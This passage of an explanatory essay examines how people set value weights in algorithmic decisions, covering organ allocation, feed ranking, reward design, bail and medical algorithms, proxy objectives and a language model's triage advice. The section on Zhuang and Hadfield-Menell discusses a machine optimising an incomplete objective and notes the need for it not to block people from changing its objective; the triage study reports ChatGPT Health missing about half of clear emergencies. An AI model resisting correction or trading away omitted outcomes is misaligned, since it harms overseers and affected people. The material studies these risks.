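The proposed remedy was to give nearby hospitals more points, so that fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list. Committee members pointed out that skipping had fallen in the previous two months without any change in the rules, and that nobody had good data on its causes. A registry representative warned that more weight on distance might make skipping worse by reducing access for patients who are short or have type O blood. According to the summary of the 17 November meeting (OPTN, 2025), all 12 members who voted wanted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring. When asked for a fallback, nine chose a weight of 15 with a new distance scale, and three abstained.

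Three days later the board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). It took effect on 7 May 2026 and will expire after a year unless the board makes it permanent.

The other weights all shrank by the same proportion, so the trade-offs among them stayed the same. A type O patient's 4.72 points count for as much against urgency as the earlier 5 did. The effect of distance grew by more than the move from 10 to 15 suggests. Under the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 1.3 points less than one at 400, and now scores 9 points less. Within that range, being 300 miles further away cancels the whole advantage of type O over type A.

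The committee had seen simulations of this option, in which lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list fell from 16 to 14, and deaths rose slightly, possibly by chance. These results don't show whether organisations will follow the list more often.

The board was using the weight to change how organisations behave. Nobody had argued that short journeys were worth more than people thought in 2021, so it will be hard to tell later what the 15 stands for. It will also be hard to tell whether the change worked, because skipping was already declining. OPTN plans to monitor August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period because people were more aware of the problem then. That should help, but it can't show what would have happened without the new weights.

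Many of the public comments that OPTN received by July 2026 opposed the change. The University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme feared more deaths among patients who are hard to match. LifeLink of Georgia, an organ procurement organisation, accepted that the board had the final say but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. If the board said that it had raised the weight only to reduce skipping, a later board would know to lower it again if skipping stopped for other reasons.

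### Facebook's points for emoji reactions

Companies that rank posts for billions of people also revise their weights, usually with less public explanation. In 2017 Facebook began to count an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes, reasoning that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus described what followed in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, a 2021 Washington Post article based on internal documents.

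By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. The company lowered the weight on anger in steps and set it to zero in September 2020, while making "love" and "sad" worth two likes. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active on Facebook as before.

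Facebook revised the weight partly because it learned that anger was linked to misinformation, which it hadn't known when it chose five points. The link mattered only because some employees wanted less misinformation, and they had to argue for years with colleagues who put other goals first. Part of that argument was unnecessary, because removing the points didn't reduce activity. An earlier trial could have shown this, and nobody would have had to decide how much activity to give up for less misinformation.

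Twitter, now X, published some of its ranking weights in 2023. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted report to moderators counted heavily against a post. Its engineers said they had first set the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally to the average score, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Under that starting rule, an action gets a large weight because it is rare, whether or not it matters much to anyone. The ranking code X released in January 2026 uses a newer model to predict what people will do, but it still adds up the predictions using weights, including negative ones for blocking, muting and reporting.

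### Tuning weights until the algorithm behaves

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its designers choose how much reward each event brings, so these numbers act as weights. Designers commonly pick initial weights, train the program, watch what it does and adjust the weights until it does better. The outcomes that prompt these revisions depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the weights.

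Serena Booth and colleagues examined this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. The program can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its real task is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. They found that rewards that worked well with one learning algorithm, or with one setting of it, could work badly with another. When they watched experts design rewards for the task, they saw the experts overfit rewards to particular algorithms or settings in the same way.

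The experts also tended to rate each situation separately, whereas the algorithm maximises the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step when the program is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 otherwise. A program that stays beside the water and never eats collects 50 points in 100 steps, while one that walks back and forth, and is comfortable for 40 steps and thirsty for the other 60, collects only 40. The rewards therefore favour going hungry, even though the ranking of individual situations looks sensible, and a better algorithm would only learn to go hungry more reliably.

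Bradley Knox and colleagues looked for similar mistakes in published research on self-driving cars, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023). One of their checks asks how often a car could crash before the reward function would rather it stayed parked. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 100, and staying parked earns nothing. If p is the chance of a crash, driving is better when

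10 × (1 − p) > 100 × p,

so the car should drive as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. Every reward function that Knox and colleagues could check in this way preferred driving even at crash rates far above those of drunk teenagers.

The designers of those systems surely didn't think crashes were so unimportant. In the example, the penalty would have to be about a million points for the program to keep the car parked unless it could drive a million kilometres per crash. A designer who set the penalty that high might find that the program never learned to move, and might lower it until the program did. The 100 would then reflect what one algorithm could learn from, and would be a poor guide for judging the finished car or training a better algorithm. Designers can avoid this by recording separately how bad they think a crash is, and judging the car by that figure whatever rewards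 they used in training.

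## Automating individual cases while people keep the weights

A hospital can use a predictive model to estimate each patient's risk and leave the decision to a doctor, or it can also let software decide by comparing the risk with a threshold. Either way, people decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and the threshold depends on that weighting. Many studies have found that algorithms predict better than people, and some have found that they would also decide individual cases better. These studies don't show that human values are dispensable, because people set the objective by which the researchers judged both the algorithm and the humans.

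### Comparing people with algorithms

Some studies compare only predictions, as Dawes did with students' grades. Dressel and Farid found that people could predict reoffending about as well as a tool that courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the comparison under different conditions. Participants ranked offenders about as well as the statistical tools did when they had only a few facts about each one, but the tools did better when more information was available. Ranking people by risk doesn't require a cost ratio, so this result has no bearing on values.

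Comparisons of decisions are harder to interpret, because a decision depends on a threshold as well as a prediction. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, warn that doctors can look worse than a model just because they use different thresholds. Suppose one doctor flags 20% of ill patients and 4% of healthy ones, another flags 80% and 64%, and the model could match either doctor exactly if given the right threshold. On average, the two doctors flag 50% of ill patients and 34% of healthy ones. The model, using a single threshold that also flags 34% of healthy patients, might flag 58% of ill ones. It looks better, although each doctor predicts as well as it does. The doctors could get the same improvement by agreeing on a threshold.

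Feng and colleagues therefore compared a model with each doctor separately, using records of free pre-pregnancy health checks for couples in China. Some doctors had flagged almost every pregnancy as high-risk and others almost none. The model outperformed 46.1% of the doctors, after allowing for the small number of cases each had seen. Replacing those doctors' diagnoses with the model's raised the overall true positive rate by 46.6% and lowered the false positive rate by 10.1%. Like Rambachan's test of judges, this comparison could count a doctor's extra caution with some patients as poor prediction, even if the doctor had a good reason for it.

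### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of decisions. The researchers used the records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City and trained a model on those whom judges had released. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

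In one simulation, "crime", meaning failure to appear in court, fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed. Alternatively, the share jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. Failure to appear was the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

To see what the percentages mean, suppose that judges jail 250 of every 1,000 defendants and that 100 of those they release miss court:

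| | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 250 | 100 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 250 | 75 |
| Algorithm, same number missing court | 145 | 100 |

Each of the algorithm's policies improves one measure and leaves the other unchanged, so it is better than the judges' decisions for any positive weights on the two measures.

The algorithm makes better options available, but it can't determine which of the two policies a city should want, so people need weights to choose between them. The first policy prevents 25 more missed appearances but jails 105 more people, so it is the better choice only if a missed appearance is more than 4.2 times as bad as a detention.

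### Payoffs missing from both measures

The argument that no weights are needed holds only if the two measures include everything that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges might also care about violent crime or racial inequality. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These checks rule out some of the most obvious ways the algorithm could have done harm.

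Other payoffs may not appear in the records. Suppose the 250 people jailed by the judges include 50 parents of young children, and the 250 jailed under the algorithm include 150. The algorithm still results in 25 fewer missed appearances, but it separates 100 more parents from their children. If the extra harm of jailing a parent is more than a quarter of the harm of a missed appearance, the judges' decisions are better. The court's figures would still show fewer missed appearances and the same number of people jailed.

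The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the algorithm's ranking, but they may not. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which some caseworkers received software that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues note that staff who disagree with the goals of such a system may disregard its advice.

### Judges who override recommendations

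*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied how judges use this kind of advice in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. A scoring tool added up points for factors such as age and criminal record and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

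A judge might override the tool because she values liberty more than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, they compare those 90 with the 90 whom the tool scores as least risky. If the same share of each group misses court or faces a new arrest, the judge may just have a more lenient threshold. If the share is higher in her group, she was worse than the tool at choosing whom to release.

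By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their choices raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

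Differences in how judges might weigh types of misconduct don't seem to explain the result, which was similar when the researchers counted only missed appearances, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each type by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the tool. At least 74% also did worse within every group of defendants they examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

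The other 10% of judges did better than the tool, and on average the better judges also had smaller racial disparities. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores. They also treated the factors in the score in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the tool left out:

- The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact said much about risk. They were more willing than the better judges to release people whom court staff had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.
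- Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.
- In a survey, the better judges put more importance on mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

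Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' advantage. They ordered supervision and drug or alcohol treatment more often, and relied less on cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, they account for some of the advantage, and an algorithm that only recommends release or detention can't reproduce that part.

A court might want to let only its better judges override the tool. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences aren't just luck. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Experience, political party and legal training didn't predict which judges were best, though former police officers were less likely to be among them.

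### Passing the uncertain cases to people

Software can also decide some cases and leave the rest to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to divide cases in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, without internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities before showing them to anyone.

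In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better by agreeing with it. For example, they were right about 79% of the time on a statement it rated 81% likely to be true. When the AI was unsure, participants were more accurate than it was, and at a rating of 57% they were right about 64% of the time. The best policy was therefore to automate the decision when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to pass the rest to people.

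A second stage with new participants tested this policy and several others:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probabilities helped when they had to decide every case. Once the cases the AI was confident about were automated, showing the probabilities added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The AI was less sure about the cases left to people, and a rating of, say, 57% isn't much help to someone who is already looking up the answer.

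Participants responded too little to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings. In the first stage, 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split, but this barely reduced their accuracy.

These results depend on who the people are and how good the AI is. The participants were members of the public, and experts might add more. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the best policy would pass a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people. That policy would be negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

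The division of cases between the AI and people also depends on people's weights. Agarwal and colleagues chose the division that maximises accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though their method allows other objectives. If a newspaper thinks accepting a false statement is 9 times as bad as rejecting a true one, it should automatically accept a statement only if the AI's probability that the statement is true is above 90%.

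A statement rated at 81% would get an automatic rejection, with an expected cost of 0.81. People misjudge 21% of such statements. If they accept a false statement in 5% of these cases and reject a true one in 16%, their expected cost is 0.05 × 9 + 0.16 = 0.61, so the newspaper should pass these statements to people. If they instead accept a false one in 10% of cases and reject a true one in 11%, their expected cost is 1.01, and the newspaper should automate the decision. To choose between the two, the newspaper needs its own cost ratio and a record of which mistakes people make, as well as accuracy figures.

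### What overrides can show about the weights

A person can override a model because they have information it lacks, because they use different value weights, or by mistake. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended releasing 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%. Overrides in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the judges as a group weren't applying a very different threshold. They mostly differed from the tool in which defendants they released. Individual judges did differ in leniency, with release rates from just over 70% to more than 95%.

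A low override rate can also be misleading, because people may follow recommendations that don't match their own weights. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

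Overrides are more informative when they follow a pattern. Suppose a hospital has decided that a missed illness is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so its software recommends referring every patient whose risk is above 10%. Doctors can override the software, and the hospital later finds out who was ill:

| Predicted risk | Sent home despite the recommendation | Ill, among those sent home | Ill, among those referred |
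|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | 85% | 12% | 13% |
| 15–20% | 70% | 17% | 18% |
| 20–25% | 10% | 22% | 23% |
| Above 25% | 2% | 38% | 40% |

The doctors are acting as if the threshold were about 20%, which implies a ratio of 4:1. The patients they sent home were ill almost as often as those they referred, so the doctors don't seem to know anything important that the model missed. The model isn't overestimating the risks either, and random mistakes would not produce such a sharp change at 20%.

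The doctors may still have underestimated these patients' risk, so the hospital should show them the table before reconsidering the ratio. If they would still send the same patients home, they disagree with the ratio.

The hospital then needs to know why. If a referral means a night on a trolley in a crowded corridor, and the committee that chose 9:1 hadn't considered that, the ratio was probably wrong. If the doctors were avoiding paperwork, the hospital should simplify the forms and keep the ratio.

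Overrides may also cluster in one group of patients. If doctors follow the software except when a patient is very frail, they may think that a hospital stay is itself dangerous for frail people. If they are right, an unnecessary referral harms frail patients more than it harms others, and no single ratio will suit everyone.

A hospital that automates its high-confidence cases loses this evidence, because nobody is there to override the software. It could keep some of the evidence by asking doctors to decide a random sample of those cases without seeing the software's decisions. If the doctors regularly send home patients whom the software refers, the hospital can investigate the reasons in the same way.

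## When a convenient measure replaces human-set weights

Engineers can build a system before anyone has decided how much each outcome matters. They still have to give it something to optimise, and the easiest choice is a quantity already in the records, such as clicks, costs or arrests. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people value. Anything the proxy omits gets a weight of zero, even if nobody intended that.

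Users of X write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the general goal of keeping people entertained doesn't help companies decide which post to show someone next. Social media companies therefore use engagement as a proxy. They predict actions such as clicks, likes and replies, and rank posts by those predictions.

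Omitting an outcome from the proxy gives it a weight of zero, which does little harm if the system doesn't affect that outcome. The harm comes when the omitted outcome competes with the measured one for something limited. A feed has room for only so many posts, so a post that attracts clicks may displace one that the reader would have found more useful.

### How optimising a proxy can lower utility

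*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this competition mathematically. In its model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising. The person gives a machine an objective that contains only some of them, and the machine keeps improving that objective.

Their example is a social media feed with four attributes, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose a company values ad revenue (A) and its users' well-being (W) equally, so its utility is A + W. Showing posts in order of date brings in no revenue and gives a well-being of 50. The company can raise revenue by promoting posts that attract clicks. It starts with the least harmful ones, so each unit of revenue costs more well-being than the one before:

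W = 50 − A²/20.

| Ad revenue | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 40 | −30 | 10 |

A machine that maximises revenue alone moves steadily down the table. Utility is highest at a revenue of 10, because after that each unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than one unit. At 20, utility is back to its starting level, and beyond that the company would have been better off without the machine. A trial that ended at 10 would have made revenue look like a good objective.

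Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, if two conditions hold:

- Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Rising costs, as in the table, can ensure this. If each unit of revenue always cost half a unit of well-being, utility would keep rising and the theorem would not apply.
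- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If a rule kept well-being from dropping below 40, revenue would stop at about 14 and utility would end at about 54, which is better than at the start.

Many real settings violate these conditions. A hospital that minimises costs can't cut nursing below a legal minimum if inspectors enforce one. In the model, every attribute uses up resources, but some real improvements pay for themselves. When hospital staff wash their hands more often, for example, patients get fewer infections and the hospital spends less on treating them. The theorem is also about optimisation that continues indefinitely with the same objective, whereas companies sometimes change theirs, as Facebook did when it cut the points for angry reactions. The result is most worrying for a powerful system that runs for a long time without review and can affect things that no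 rule protects.

### Holding the rest constant or updating the objective

One remedy is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes as they are. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. In the example, the machine could raise revenue only in ways that did not reduce well-being, such as making pages load faster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult, because the machine would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

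Their other remedy is to update the objective at regular intervals. At each review, people work out how much utility each attribute would add per unit of resources, and put the attributes that would add the most into the objective. In the example, revenue is the better use of resources until it reaches 10, and well-being is better after that. If the company reviews the objective after every 5 units of revenue, it can stop raising revenue at 10, when utility is 55. If it waits until revenue reaches 30, utility will have fallen to 35.

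This works only if the machine doesn't sacrifice omitted attributes unless that improves its objective. If it might destroy them for almost no gain, the safest course is to switch it off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it mustn't stop them from changing its objective. People also have to know which attributes currently matter most, so they still have to set value weights and reconsider them at every review.

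Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, even if the objective can contain only two attributes at a time. People choose the two attributes that would add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, let the machine trade one against the other while everything else stays constant, and then choose again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with other work on limiting how strongly a system optimises. A limit would also help in the example, but someone would have to know to set it at 10.

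### A health programme that predicted costs

A proxy can also do harm without runaway optimisation. Many US health systems have programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large hospital, with records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

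The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The algorithm did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered those in the rest of the top 45%. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

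The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore gave a lower score to a Black patient than to an equally ill white patient. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, less trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

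Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, and the share rose to 46.5%. A hospital shouldn't expect that figure from a corrected algorithm. The simulation used the number of illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm can only predict, and it never brought in a sick white patient from below the cut-off. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, which give a better idea of what changing the target would do. The figures are for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

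| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

### Why accurate predictions hid the problem

The usual checks would have missed this fault because they compare predictions with the recorded outcome, which was cost. The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Retraining on newer data would have reproduced the difference in spending, perhaps more accurately. To find the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the scores with health measures the algorithm wasn't predicting, such as blood pressure,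 blood sugar and the number of illnesses.

Cost also seemed a reasonable choice because sicker people cost more on average and one aim of the programme was to save money. An industry review had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same type of model and input data but tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements of this kind in a later version.

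Other researchers have since used the case to test new algorithms. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used the records of only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same programme to study which risk factors a model should include when its target is a proxy. More information isn't always better with such a target. For example, if people who live far from a clinic spend less on care but are just as ill, adding distance to the model will improve its predictions of cost but make it worse at finding people in need.

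### Engagement and what users say they want

Companies that rank posts by engagement treat people's behaviour as evidence of their preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this assumption on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they reported what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

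The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the selected tweets. They wanted to see the selected tweets only slightly more than the latest ones (0.06), and they liked the selected political tweets less than the latest political ones (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

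Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed had less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers happier.

However, the reduction in hostility was one-sided. The new feed removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. It also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed was much less hostile and did not show readers more tweets from their own side. But that rule relies on the researchers' own judgement that hostility is bad, which did not come from the users' answers.

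Nobody used the new feed, and the researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A real platform could offer civil posts from political opponents that people might say they wanted, but it would have far fewer survey answers per post. Platforms already survey some users about individual posts and train models to predict the answers. At a workshop, experts from seven large platforms agreed that using these predictions in rankings can make people more likely to keep using a site.

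Some kinds of engagement are better proxies for users' values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted correlated with users' own at −0.15. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat study the promoted values matched Republicans' own very slightly.

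Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. The weights that X published in 2023 favoured replies heavily over likes, so the company could probably improve the match by changing those weights, without asking users anything. The evidence on replies is thin, though, because few of the 961 likes, reposts and replies collected from 149 people were replies.

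### Changing the target in real feeds

Researchers have begun to test other targets by rearranging people's feeds with browser extensions. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,256 users of X. For a week before the US election, one group saw far fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Among a group that saw more of these posts, feelings cooled by about 2.5 degrees. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly, although the study could have missed small effects.

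*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of five rankings, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, including this one, so the result could be due to chance, but it is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

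The new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. X, at least, might therefore be able to reduce hostility without users spending less time there. But people reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly because of the ranking that added news and another that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The researchers had aimed to reduce hostility, and some of their rankings did so but worsened something else that users cared about.

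Replacing a proxy may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users to use either X's algorithm or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. People who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties, so the bad feeling that Milli and colleagues measured right after each tweet may not last.

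How a platform asks people what they want also affects the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes, and 29% preferred a standard feed. Among people who set up their feed with a structured form instead, 33% preferred that feed and 28% preferred the standard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

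### When a proxy is better than human weights

One could reply that weights set by people are proxies too. Earlier sections described people whose weights changed when a form split an objective into parts, and doctors who might override software to avoid paperwork. Some people also choose weights that serve their own interests. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs might give patients' comfort very little weight, and patients would then be better off if the hospital had to follow a published measure of need instead.

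The health programme gives this reply some support. Doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors may have considered things that the records don't show, but a better proxy would probably have done more for the sickest patients than the doctors did. The New York bail study likewise found that a model could have reduced missed court appearances without jailing more people.

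A measured proxy is likely to beat human weights when it tracks what people value with equal accuracy in every group, when the system can't do much damage to whatever the proxy omits, and when nobody can easily manipulate it. The number of chronic conditions meets the first requirement better than cost does, but not perfectly, because people who rarely see a doctor have undiagnosed illnesses. It could also become less reliable once it is used to allocate places, since a clinic could raise its patients' scores by recording more diagnoses.

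Human weights are better when the people setting them know about an important outcome that isn't in the records, and when they have to answer to those affected. They are also better when a proxy's errors keep falling on the same people. Suppose a programme repeatedly has to give a place to the sicker of two patients. A doctor chooses correctly 70% of the time and makes mistakes at random. A proxy chooses correctly 80% of the time, but it is wrong whenever the sicker patient lives far from a clinic, and only then. The proxy never gives a place to these patients, whereas the doctor would give one to 70% of them. Someone still has to decide whether the proxy's higher accuracy justifies excluding them.

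## When a language model makes the trade-off

People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital rarely say how many unnecessary trips they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, but the right answer depends on that trade-off. A language model that recommends an action therefore has implicit weights, meaning a trade-off it applies without stating it. Its developers may never have chosen these weights. Researchers can estimate them by comparing the model's recommendations with the probabilities it gives, much as an analyst infers a doctor's trade-off from her referrals.

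### A test of emergency advice

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should monitor the problem at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room immediately. It chose the emergency room for only 48% of the clear emergencies.

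Yamin and colleagues wanted to know whether ChatGPT Health had failed to recognise the emergencies or had acted as if missing them didn't matter much. They no longer had access to the version that had been tested, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran it, and five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation, and whether the patient should go to the emergency room, yes or no, in another, so that neither answer could influence the other.

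The main analysis used 576 case versions, including 64 emergencies. It left out 384 versions in which doctors thought the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency room. All the models ranked the patients well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but their decisions differed. Without any stated priorities, the models other than ChatGPT Health in the main comparison caught 94–100% of the emergencies and wrongly referred 12–28% of the other patients. ChatGPT Health had wrongly referred about 10%.

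Yamin and colleagues then gave each model explicit priorities, for example by telling it that a missed emergency had a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and asking it to minimise the expected cost. With a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini detected roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. The researchers concluded that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals could explain much of ChatGPT Health's failure.

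The weights placed on missed emergencies and false alarms can't fully explain why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. A rule based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more of them with the same number of false alarms. Changing the weights only moves the threshold, so no choice of weights could close that gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have applied a single consistent trade-off. Its instructions and safeguards, which OpenAI has not published, might also have made a difference.

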